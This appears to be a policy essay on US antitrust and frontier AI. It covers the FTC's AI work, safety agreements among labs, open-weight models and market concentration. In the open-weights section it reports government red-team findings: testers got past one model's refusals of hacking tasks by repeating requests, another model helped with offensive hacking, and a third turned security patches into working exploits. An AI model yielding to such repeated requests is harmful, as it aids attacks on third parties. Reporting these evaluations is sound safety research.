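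The dissenters thought an imperfect guide was better than none. Holyoak wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the withdrawal "leaves businesses grasping in the dark" and that the majority had four years to fix whatever it disliked. Ferguson again objected, in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), that the outgoing commission's time for such reviews was over. In *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Longstanding Competitor Collaborations Guidance*, lawyers at Vinson & Elkins also questioned the agencies' legal reasoning, because the agencies had not explained how the newer cases changed the law.

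The majority reasonably objected to safe harbours that Congress never enacted, but its advice to consult the statutes and case law was of little use to a company planning something new. Foley & Lardner's *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors* noted that the agencies said they were not changing how they would analyse collaborations, so withdrawing the guidelines made safety research harder to plan without making it illegal.

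Ferguson later became FTC chair, and on February 23, 2026, the two agencies opened a public inquiry into replacement guidance. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said the earlier commission had acted "entirely out of spite and resentment". Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Antitrust Division, said the law encouraged collaborations that help competition. The agencies asked for comments by April 24 on joint licensing, conditional dealing with competitors, algorithmic pricing, information and data sharing, and labour collaborations. Their examples did not include safety agreements, but new advice on information sharing could affect how labs exchange accident reports.

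*AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Information Exchanges*, from the think tank American Action Forum, discusses the inquiry. It describes collaborations as often helpful to competition but also considers the risks of new guidelines. In this discussion, AI is mainly a tool companies might use to coordinate prices. Advice written for that problem may be of little help in judging an agreement to make AI itself less dangerous.

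### Khan's answer to socially minded mergers

Khan addressed claims of public benefit more directly in a December 2022 Wall Street Journal article about environmental, social and governance (ESG) commitments. Heather (2023), an executive at the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, quotes its central rule: if a merger would crush competition, the companies cannot save it by "swearing to use their power for whatever they view as the greater good."

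At a Federalist Society event in November 2023, Khan again said that companies sometimes admitted their merger was a problem for competition, then offered ESG commitments in return for approval, according to Legal Dive. The FTC refused these offers. When senators asked about joint ESG efforts, Khan replied that companies seeking an exemption had to learn "that there is no such thing". The Washington Examiner's *Liberal antitrust targets Amazon but ignores the ESG cartel* also quotes Khan's view that solutions to problems such as climate change are often "a job for legislators and other policy makers".

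This is the closest the Khan FTC came to ruling on a safety defence. Two labs that promised to develop AI more carefully if allowed to merge would be making the same kind of offer. The promise would depend on the managers' good behaviour, while the merger would permanently remove a competitor. A neo-Brandeisian would also object to the managers deciding for everyone else what the greater good requires.

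ESG agreements short of a merger are another comparison. Wachtell Lipton's *Antitrust and ESG* (2023) advised that companies can usually share best practices, set voluntary standards and exchange information that is not competitively sensitive, especially if they lack market power and do not coerce or exclude anyone. Labs could probably share many safety methods this way. But American Action Forum's *ESG Pledges Risk Antitrust Infractions* warns that banks that jointly stopped financing fossil fuels might be restricting output, and a coordinated slowdown is much closer to that boycott. According to Dechert's *FTC Chairman Discloses Agency Is Looking At Collusion On ESG Practices* (2025), Ferguson said in May 2025 that the FTC was looking into agreements not to invest in fossil fuels.

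The analogy is weaker where safety is part of the product. An AI model that is less likely to leak private records is a better product for customers who use it to handle them, whereas a company's promise to plant trees does not improve its software. Labs that jointly developed a protection against leaks could therefore defend the project as improving quality, without asking for a social exemption.

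This argument does not cover dangers that fall mainly on people other than the buyer. Even where buyers benefit, the labs would have to show why they need to restrict competition to provide that benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by a society of professional engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court would not accept a defence that treated competition itself as the danger. Labs that say racing makes everyone careless would face the same problem.

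### Does this approach just pick favourites?

These positions imply that an agreement should be judged by who gains power from it, over whom, and who supervises its use, though none of the writers states this test formally. Drivers who bargain with Uber gain some power over a company that already sets their fares. Farmers' cooperatives can be larger, but the Secretary of Agriculture supervises them. A slowdown would give the leading labs power over customers and smaller developers, and without a public supervisor the labs alone would decide how long it lasted.

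Critics see favouritism in this. In 2014 an FTC official, defending cases against small associations, wrote that "competitors are expected to compete", whether they are businesses or individuals. If a rule depends on sympathy for one side, every industry has a reason to present itself as the weaker party. Higher pay for drivers may also raise fares for passengers, some of whom are no richer than the drivers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Last-Minute Biden Labor-Antitrust Initiatives May 'Have No Future'* argued that the 2025 labour statement could harm consumers without really helping workers.

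Heather makes a related charge against Khan. The FTC refused to let companies defend a merger by promising social benefits, but under Khan it reportedly asked merging companies about matters unrelated to competition. Its strategic plan also listed health, safety and privacy risks among the harms it wanted to prevent. Companies could reasonably complain if such concerns counted against them but never in their favour.

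Paul replies that the law already favours large firms, because it lets them do internally what it forbids small firms to do together. Vaheesan argues in *Accommodating Capital and Policing Labor* that Congress meant the antitrust laws to restrain big business while preserving workers' ability to act together. Commissioner Bedoya made the same case in *Remarks on the Issuance of the Labor Exemption Policy Statement* (2025), recalling that lawmakers had been trying to stop trusts such as Standard Oil.

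These replies answer the charge of inconsistency, but they don't show where to draw the line between weak and strong. They also don't remove the cost to consumers, which Paul would weigh against the value of reasonable earnings for small producers. Congress has settled part of the question for workers and farmers by statute, but Amazon's merchants and the labs have no comparable exemption.

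## What did the Khan FTC say about AI and catastrophic risk?

The FTC under Khan published a great deal about AI but almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Between April 2023 and January 2025, its officials warned of fraud, discrimination, surveillance, and control over the chips and data that AI developers need. The agency seems never to have issued an official statement on whether AI could kill large numbers of people or escape human control. We can therefore only infer how it would have treated a safety agreement from how it treated other dangers.

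### Fraud, bias and control of inputs

In April 2023 the FTC joined the Justice Department's civil rights division and two other federal agencies in stating that existing laws apply to automated systems. Khan summarized this as "no AI exemption", a phrase FTC officials repeated for the rest of her term. The law firm Morgan Lewis quotes the agency as explaining that the laws against collusion, discrimination and deception "still entirely apply".

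The next month, Khan (2023) gave a fuller account in *We Must Regulate A.I. Here's How*, published in the New York Times. She compared the arrival of chatbots with the mid-2000s, when Google and Facebook offered free services and paid for them by tracking their users. Those companies then bought or shut out their challengers. Khan blamed policy choices for this outcome and wanted officials to choose differently with AI.

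Most of the article lists risks. A handful of companies controlled the cloud services, computing power and data that start-ups need, and could use that control to favor some over others. Pricing software could help competitors collude on the price of anything from laundry detergent to bowling lanes. Scammers could use AI to write convincing emails to particular victims and clone voices for extortion. Models trained on flawed or private data could unfairly deny people jobs and housing, or expose their personal details.

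Fortune (2023) compared Khan's concerns with warnings that AI might overpower its creators, and called the concentration of AI's benefits a "much more immediate" risk. The comparison was Fortune's own, as Khan's article doesn't mention such warnings.

Khan described companies racing to deploy and monetize AI, and asked whether the country could stay ahead without "race-to-the-bottom business models". Safety advocates use similar language about labs that skimp on testing, but Khan was referring to surveillance, and she proposed enforcing the law and keeping markets open. One of her examples was IBM, which began selling software separately from its computers when it faced antitrust scrutiny in the late 1960s. Khan credited that decision with starting the American software industry.

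FTC staff developed the competition argument in a June 2023 post. Building a large model from scratch takes huge amounts of data, scarce engineers and expensive computing power. A company that sells computing power and also makes AI products could favour itself over its customers. It could tie a new AI tool to software that people already use, or buy a small rival before it became a threat. Staff also expected some models to improve as more people used them, which would help an early leader stay ahead.

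The post gives one example of dangerous misuse, in which people removed the restrictions from open-source image generators and used them to make intimate pictures of others without consent. Staff mentioned this as a drawback of open models, which they otherwise thought could help newcomers. They returned to the subject in a 2024 post on open-weight models.

### Investigations and the "no exemption" rule

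In July 2023 the FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI and, according to The Verge, asked for documents about possible harm to consumers from false information. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a public statement that said reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November the commission made it easier for staff to issue civil investigative demands, which resemble subpoenas, in matters involving AI.

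Khan set out four principles at the FTC's summit on AI in January 2024. The agency would look for bottlenecks, examine how business models shape incentives, align "liability with capability and control", and write clear rules into its remedies. The third principle is the most obviously relevant to catastrophic risk. It meant looking beyond the person who broke the law to the companies that made the offence possible, as the FTC had done when it pursued internet phone providers over illegal robocalls. The same reasoning could apply to a lab whose model helped someone build a weapon, but Khan's examples were robocalls and payment scams.

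The FTC could also impose a severe remedy by requiring a company to delete a model. Its list of its technology work names five cases, including ones against Amazon's Alexa and Weight Watchers, in which it required a company to delete models or algorithms trained on data that the company had obtained or kept improperly. The grounds for these orders were unrelated to how dangerous the models were.

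At the summit Khan added that companies could not use "claims of innovation as a cover for lawbreaking". She also warned companies that cited privacy and security when refusing to let their products work with others. In July 2024 Khan, Kanter and their counterparts in Brussels and London returned to this second point in *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024), which promised that such claims would be "closely scrutinized". The suspicion is reasonable, because a dominant company can cite security to shut out a competitor. A lab that restricted access to a model because the model was dangerous would have faced the same suspicion, though it could still have justified the restriction with good evidence.

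The four officials worried about control of key inputs, the spread of existing market power into AI, and partnerships that let large companies neutralise their challengers. They promised to act before these risks became "entrenched or irreversible harms". People who fear extinction from AI make a similar argument for early action, because no regulator could reverse extinction. But the officials were talking about markets, and Khan had long argued that antitrust enforcers who wait for proof of harm act too late.

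In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases about deception involving AI. DoNotPay had advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". Rytr sold a writing tool that could produce detailed customer reviews with no basis in what the user told it. Ferguson and Holyoak dissented in the Rytr case. The harms in these cases were lost money and misleading claims, and they came from what people promised or did with fairly ordinary software.

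### The study of AI partnerships

The FTC's most detailed work on the leading labs was a study of their investors. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to answer questions about three partnerships. It used section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which allows the agency to study business practices without accusing anyone of an offence. Staff published the results in the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) on January 17, three days before Trump's inauguration. They gave these publicly reported sums:

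| Partnership | Investment | Developer's commitment to buy cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon–Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google–Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Staff called the arrangement "circular spending" because much of the money came back to the investor as payment for computing power, as the last column shows. The investor therefore risked less than the headline sum. One cloud company noted internally that if its partner failed, it could resell the equipment or use it itself.

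Besides shares, the investors received commitments to use their clouds and rights to their partners' technology. OpenAI had to use Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before launching it on its partner's cloud. More than one investor could use its partner's core technology. One described its deal as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive, and at least one planned to train its models on the partner's outputs. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said publicly that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation".

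Staff were concerned first about access to computing power and engineers, because a cloud company might favour the developer it had invested in. One cloud company had admitted in 2023 that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods. Staff were also concerned that developers would find it hard to leave their cloud partners. In July 2019 OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and it was apparently still moving 17 months later. Their third concern was that investors building competing products would receive confidential information from developers, as one investor did when it saw its partner's revenue figures every week.

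Staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law. When Khan announced the report, she said it showed how such deals could "deprive start-ups of key AI inputs".

The report does not discuss catastrophic risk, although some of its evidence is relevant to it. The FTC had asked the companies to identify who could influence decisions to launch, develop or discontinue a product, and what oversight rights each investor held. An investor with early access to a model might notice a hazard that the developer had missed, or might press for a quick release to recover its money. Staff considered what these rights meant for competition and did not ask which effect was more likely. They explained how developers "align" a model with human preferences to show that the work needs a lot of paid labour.

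The findings also complicate any safety agreement between these companies. Google competes with Anthropic and owns part of it, so an agreement between the two would not be between fully independent rivals. Developers were already passing technical and financial information to investors, which concerned FTC staff. Regular private meetings on safety would have created another way to share such information, unless the companies avoided discussing product plans and revenue.

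### Were even the competition concerns premature?

The two Republican commissioners voted to publish the report but objected to the section on areas to watch. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, advised readers to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three deals could not support predictions about an industry, and staff had said that analyzing the effects on competition was beyond their scope. Ferguson feared that hasty regulation would strangle AI "in its cradle" or drive it to hostile countries. He also wanted the FTC to stop large technology companies from controlling the developers that might displace them, so he shared much of Khan's concern about the investors.

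Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, agreed with him and suggested a different subject for future study. Some of the companies had made commitments to the Biden administration about how they would develop or deploy AI, and Holyoak wondered whether contracts between the companies might turn those commitments into limits on free speech. Her question comes closer to safety agreements than anything in the staff report, and she treats joint commitments as a possible threat.

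Free-market critics had objected from the start. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Keep the FTC's Hands off Artificial Intelligence* described the 20-page demand to OpenAI as the product of a "general panic" and of the agency's wish to involve itself everywhere.

Ferguson was right that the evidence was limited, and British regulators had already closed their own inquiries into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. But the staff based their concerns on contracts and internal documents, and a study meant to catch problems early has to suggest where they might appear. The criticism also helps explain the silence on catastrophic risk, since commissioners who dismissed concern about a documented chip shortage as speculation were very unlikely to accept a staff report on extinction.

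### Did the FTC keep to its job or discount the risk?

The law partly supports the view that the FTC was keeping to its job. Congress told it to police unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive practices, and most of its cases begin with a company's conduct and identifiable victims. Other parts of the government had taken on the larger dangers. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to collect safety test results from developers of the most powerful models, and the same order encouraged the FTC to use its existing powers to protect competition, consumers and workers. Khan had also said, about climate change, that some problems should be left to legislators.

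Still, the FTC could have done more under the statute. A practice can be unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. A lab that carelessly released a dangerous model might meet that test, and one that lied about its safety testing could face a deception case. Khan's FTC read its powers broadly in other areas, such as gig work. Khan also did not need a case to raise catastrophic risk in a speech or article.

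The evidence that the FTC's leaders discounted extreme risk is weaker. In 2021 several members of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of technology companies, joined the agency to advise Khan's office on AI. Their influence may help explain why Khan concentrated on surveillance, discrimination and corporate control. But they arrived a year before ChatGPT's release, and hiring them is consistent with several views about extinction risk. The "no exemption" rule doesn't settle the matter either, because Khan aimed it at companies that thought new technology excused them from existing laws, and someone who feared catastrophe could also agree with it.

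According to press reports, Khan personally put the chance that AI ends in disaster at about 15 percent. Researchers call such an estimate "p(doom)", and Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives typical figures of 10 or 20 percent, "sometimes far higher". Khan's reported figure deserves little weight without the exact question and answer, because some people use the term for extinction and others for any severe and lasting harm. The FTC's main publications on AI do not repeat it. If the figure is roughly right, though, Khan did not think the danger negligible, and the agency's silence probably reflected its mandate and priorities more than disbelief.

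Khan may also have thought that antitrust enforcement was the FTC's best contribution to safety. The Nation's *Will AI Lead to Human Extinction?* describes enforcement as a safety measure, an "essential first step" that would prevent too few people from controlling the technology. This view would fit Khan's wider politics, but she did not argue for it in her 2023 article or at the 2024 summit. It also leaves out the danger of a race between independent labs.

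## Why did the FTC back open-weight models in 2024?

The FTC backed open-weight models because these models could let start-ups build AI products without depending on a few large companies. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they largely determine what it can do. When a developer publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. Closed developers such as Anthropic keep their weights secret and sell access through an online interface, or API. In July 2024 the FTC's technology staff and Khan argued for open weights on competition grounds, and treated misuse mainly as fraud and similar harms to consumers.

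### The post and the speech

FTC staff published *On Open-Weights Foundation Models* on July 10. Foundation models are large, general models that other companies build products on. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, quotes the staff's conclusion that open weights could "drive innovation, reduce costs, increase consumer choice, and generally benefit the public", as open-source software had. Staff also noted that some of these models run on a customer's own device, which can improve privacy and make them easier to audit. Wired discovered that the FTC had later removed the post from its website, Gizmodo reported in *FTC Disappears Lina Khan's Thoughts on AI*.

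Support came from outside Khan's usual allies. At an FTC meeting in August 2024, Andy Jung, a lawyer for the free-market group TechFreedom, praised the agency for celebrating open-weight models. In *Comments of Andy Jung TechFreedom At the FTC Open Commission Meeting* (Jung, 2024), he preferred having the FTC police misuse with its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices to California's SB 1047, a proposed safety law for large models.

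On July 25, Khan spoke at Y Combinator, a San Francisco firm that invests in start-ups (*Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, 2024). She praised open-source software, citing Linux, a free operating system that now runs the New York Stock Exchange. But she said that the term "open source" did not translate neatly to AI, so the FTC would speak of "open-weights models". A programmer can read Linux's source code and rebuild the program from it, whereas weights are only the end product of training, and a developer can publish them while keeping the training data secret. *Unbundling AI Openness* therefore treats weights, data and architecture as components that a developer can disclose separately. Khan did not say how much a company must disclose before its model counts as open.

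Khan also warned about companies that use openness to attract developers and grow quickly, then restrict access once their users are locked in. Her example was Facebook, which the FTC accused of letting outside developers connect their apps and then cutting off those that challenged it. A licence could also undermine openness by preventing developers from using the weights to compete.

### How downloadable weights limit a supplier's power

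Open-weight models create competition among the companies that host them. Anthropic sets the terms for using its Claude models, but any cloud company can offer a model whose weights are public, if the licence allows it. Hosts that offer the same model have to compete on price and service. A customer that dislikes one host's prices or rules can move the model to another host, or run it on its own machines, without redesigning its product for a different model.

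Customers can also adapt the model. A hospital could train it further on medical records without sending them to the developer, and keep the improved version. No supplier can alter or withdraw the hospital's copy. Khan made a similar point about start-ups, whose costs can jump if "a model owner decides one day" to charge much more for its API.

Open-weight models restrain closed developers even when customers stay with them. In July 2026 *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the cost of hacking tasks that both an open and a closed model always solved. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A customer with only such tasks would not pay about $9 more for Claude unless switching were troublesome or Claude had some other advantage worth that much.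 Closed developers that forbid a lawful use also risk losing customers to open models. The restraint is weak wherever open models cannot yet do the job.

Open-weight models suit neo-Brandeisians because they disperse power without requiring a court to break up a company or an official to set prices. But Khan did not propose forcing companies to publish their weights, so this remedy depended on some choosing to do so.

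Open weights also do little about the cost of training. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds. NTIA thought open weights were unlikely to change the market for the most advanced models much, and might create only a perception of competition in it. Khan's speech is compatible with this, since most of the benefits she described went to companies building products on models. Open weights spread the use of AI more than the ability to train it, and customers still need someone's chips to run a large model.

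### Why openness is hard to reverse

Closed developers can watch for misuse, ban users, repair weak safeguards and withdraw a model altogether. UK AISI warned that publishing the weights removes these options permanently. Developers can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can often undo that training easily, and sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, testers overcame the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

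Evidence from 2026 suggests that this danger is no longer remote. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and US government testers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was far behind leading US models at offensive hacking but helped with it without refusing. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported a more practical test, in which it gave the open-weight model GLM 5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

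FTC staff did mention misuse in their post, writing that lower costs and barriers could expose consumers to "spam, scams, and other harmful uses" (quoted in Jung). Khan added cloned voices and sexual images made without consent, and stressed that these harms were already happening. None of these harms involves mass casualties, which is consistent with the rest of the FTC's work on AI. The law can punish fraudsters after the fact and sometimes recover the money, but punishment would be an inadequate response to an epidemic caused with the help of AI.

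NTIA considered the larger dangers, including help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, in a report published five days after Khan's speech. President Biden had requested the report in an October 2023 executive order. NTIA assessed marginal risk, the danger that publishing a model's weights adds to what people could already do with closed models and other technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out later. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, decide what level of danger would require action, and restrict access or take other measures if models reached that level. NTIA (2024) described this approach as embracing openness while actively monitoring the risks.

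This was a reasonable position when open models were much weaker, but it depends on finding dangerous abilities before a model is published. If officials find one afterward, they can stop the developer from publishing its next model but cannot recall the one already released. Monitoring therefore has to include tests before release, and someone must be able to delay a model that fails them.

Supporters of open weights reply that secrecy has dangers too. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon also signed, concedes that developers lose control of published weights. But it argues that closed models can also be breached or misused, that relying on a few closed providers creates a few points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. This is persuasive for software, because defenders can use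 the same model to find and repair flaws, but less so for biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a sufficiently capable model could help weaponize a virus quickly while defences would take years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance*.

### Open-weight models in late 2026

The federal government continued to support open models after Khan left the FTC. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged them, partly because start-ups could use them without depending on a closed provider. That September Gail Slater, then head of the Antitrust Division, gave almost the same reasoning as Khan. She said that a truly open model "removes a significant barrier to entry for startups", according to Bloomberg Law's *Open-Source AI Models Boost Competition, DOJ Antitrust Head Says* (2025).

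Chinese companies have taken the lead in releasing such models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley when Kimi K3 approached US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost. The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model in late October 2026, and Amazon followed on December 1 with Ergo. Amazon (2026) published these scores, in which higher is better:

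| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | Ergo (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, a public coding test | 77.9 | 74.2 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| AI SWE, Amazon's private coding test | 58.6 | 65.4 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Ultra Long Horizon, another private test | 13.1 | 20.5 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |

The best open model has caught up on the public test in the table but is far behind on the private ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, also found a smaller gap on public tests (four to six months) than on private ones (eight to ten months), which developers cannot easily prepare for. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general ability in the first part of 2026 and, in October, a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability. For antitrust purposes, then, open models compete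 seriously for much ordinary work, but closed developers face less competition from them on the longest and hardest tasks.

Khan's warnings still apply to these releases. According to the software site AlternativeTo's *Amazon launches Ergo, a cost-effective open-weights AI model* (2026), Amazon lets customers modify Ergo and sell products based on it if they follow its acceptable-use policy. But TechCrunch, quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), reported that Amazon had optimized the model for its own chips and that running it elsewhere might be difficult at first. Amazon may therefore give away the model and earn money from hosting it.

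A developer that publishes one model may keep a later one closed. Alibaba published the weights of a leading Qwen model in July 2025, but Epoch AI lists its Qwen 3.6 Plus, from March 2026, as available through an API. Governments can also restrict access. In October 2026 China proposed export controls that made foreign users fear losing its models, although The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was not cutting them off for now. Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that President Xi had called in July for both openness and "security and controllability". Customers can keep the weights they have downloaded, so the permanence that worries safety researchers protects customers if a supplier later closes its models, though they would still fall behind as newer models came out.

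### What open weights do to a slowdown

A slowdown among closed developers would not bind companies that publish weights. If the leading closed labs stopped improving their models for a year and open developers kept their recent pace, open models would catch up within that year. The public would then have equally capable systems with weaker safeguards. The closed labs would also lose customers, so each would have a growing reason to resume development.

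However, open developers might not keep that pace. Anthropic argues that Chinese companies stay within a few months of the US frontier partly through distillation (training a model on a better model's outputs). If so, a pause at the frontier would also slow the followers, because they would have no better outputs to copy. That would make a pause among closed labs more useful than the simple calculation suggests, but no one knows how much of the followers' progress depends on copying.

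The labs could try to solve the problem by agreeing that no one will publish weights above a certain level of ability. A neo-Brandeisian would consider this worse than the slowdown itself, because it would remove the alternative that limits what closed labs can charge or forbid, and the labs that gained from its removal would have helped write the rule. Amodei has acknowledged that a legal ban "would protect US AI companies from competition" but said that this was never his goal. A lab may still decide alone to keep its weights secret, since that involves no agreement.

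A public rule would be easier to reconcile with the FTC's position. Amodei declined to sign the July letter but says he opposes a ban, and Quartz (2026) reports that he wants mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. Like NTIA's approach, mandatory testing would not block harmless models, and public officials could decide which models are too dangerous to publish. However, Americans could still download weights from a foreign developer that ignored the rule.

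Some people think openness would slow the race. In *An open letter to Dario*, published in September 2026, the software engineer Jake Gold asked Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish the weights of every model they offer to the public. Gold (2026) expects this to slow development, presumably because a lab would earn less from being first if competitors could download its model on release day. The law would make the FTC's voluntary remedy compulsory. But it would exempt internal models, so labs could keep racing in private, and they could not recall a public model that turned out to have a dangerous ability.

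## How concentrated is frontier AI, and would more rivals make it safer?

Khan backed open weights because she thought too few companies controlled AI. In 2026 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have most of the users and most of the business spending, although their ranking depends on the measure. Whether this concentration is dangerous is a separate dispute, but neo-Brandeisians cannot avoid it, because spreading power over AI may also increase the number of companies that could cause a disaster.

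### Who leads depends on the measure

Measured by number of users, the consumer market looks fairly competitive. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports estimates by Sensor Tower, which tracks app use. *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (Tech Newsday, 2026) reports that in May ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, compared with 662 million for Google's Gemini and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude.

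ChatGPT's share of visits is very different from its share of users. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts its share of web and app sessions across six chatbots above 81 percent, with each rival below 10 percent. Both estimates can be right if ChatGPT's users return more often. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) puts average use at about 215 minutes a month for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying these figures by the user numbers gives ChatGPT roughly 71 percent of the time people spend on the three. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) gives the share of US adults who ever use each chatbot.

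The business market has a different leader. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, estimates in *2026* (2026) that businesses now spend $177 billion a year on deploying AI, drawing on a September survey of about 400 US decision-makers. The three labs receive 69 percent of that spending, up from 50 percent a year earlier, according to a Chinese newspaper's account of the report (岳, 2026, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*).

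Two other sources count companies instead of dollars. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports how many US customers of Ramp, a corporate spending platform, pay each lab. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports which platforms 162 companies mainly use to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision.

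| What is counted (2026) | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users of AI assistants, May | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | Hale |
| Sessions on six chatbots, September | over 81% | under 10% | under 10% | EconoTimes |
| US adults who ever use the chatbot, February | 44% | 24% | 6% | Pew Research Center |
| Business spending on language models through APIs | 31% | 9% | 55% | 岳 |
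| Ramp customers that pay the lab, October | 40.6% | not given | 44.8% | Kharazian |
| Main platform for AI agents, August | 33% | 24% | 11% | Marshall |

Anthropic can have few users and a large share of spending because programmers buy so much AI. Engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of the spending that Ramp could classify in October, and Kharazian calculates that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. An older survey, a16z's *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, found that OpenAI had about 56 percent of business spending. The leader may have changed since then, but the two investors also surveyed different companies.

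OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and the company says more than half came from businesses, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. OpenAI has four-fifths of chatbot sessions, but its lead is least secure in the business market. A court would have to choose among these markets before it could say how concentrated the industry is.

### Shared suppliers and owners

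The labs compete for customers but depend on the same few suppliers, some of which have invested in them, including the cloud companies in the FTC's 2025 study. Vipra and Korinek (2023) found in *Market concentration implications of foundation models* that the chip designer Nvidia had also invested in two smaller labs, Inflection AI and Cohere.

These ties have since multiplied. In February 2026, Amazon and Nvidia joined a $110 billion funding round for OpenAI. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) cites the round as evidence that new labs can raise money. The round also gave Amazon, already a large investor in Anthropic, a stake in both of the labs that receive most API spending. Such an investor gains less when one lab takes customers from the other, and might prefer both to charge more.

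Owning a stake in an AI lab doesn't prove control over it. Goldstein and Salib point out that the big technology companies do not own these labs outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they collaborate. But they concede that the markets for chips and cloud computing look much more concentrated than the market for models, and they leave those markets out of their main argument. Nvidia had a near-monopoly on the most advanced AI chips before Google's own chips began to challenge it. Vipra and Korinek describe Nvidia building up CoreWeave, a young cloud company, by giving it preferential access to scarce chips. A supplier that can do this can presumably also influence which labs grow.

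### Is frontier AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, one firm is cheaper than two producing Q₁ and Q₂, where Q₁ + Q₂ = Q, when C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂). Railways are the standard example, since a second line between the same towns duplicates the cost of the first.

Vipra and Korinek expect the market for the most capable models to tend toward concentration. Training GPT-4 cost OpenAI over $100 million, but answering one more question costs very little, so the average cost falls as a lab gains customers. With minor changes, the same model can plan a holiday or check computer code, which spreads the training cost over more uses. Newcomers must also find scarce chips and engineers. Vipra and Korinek predicted a few dominant firms at the frontier and intense competition among weaker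 models, though they allowed that such a large market might support more than one leader.

Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a law professor, think this doesn't matter much because other developers can easily stay close to the frontier. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given standard halves every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that spends far less ends up only a little behind. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, which far outperformed GPT-4, for just over $5 million. That sum leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research, but Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's published training cost leaves out research too.

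Events in 2026 support them on the speed of copying, since open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months. The open models' share of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used by US businesses rose from 11 to 19 percent in the year to September, according to 岳. But their share of spending fell from 6 to 4 percent. Businesses still use closed models for most of their work, even though these cost about $0.70 per million tokens on average and open models cost about $0.13. This is close to the two-tier market that Vipra and Korinek predicted, in which followers compete hard with one another while the leaders keep most of the money.

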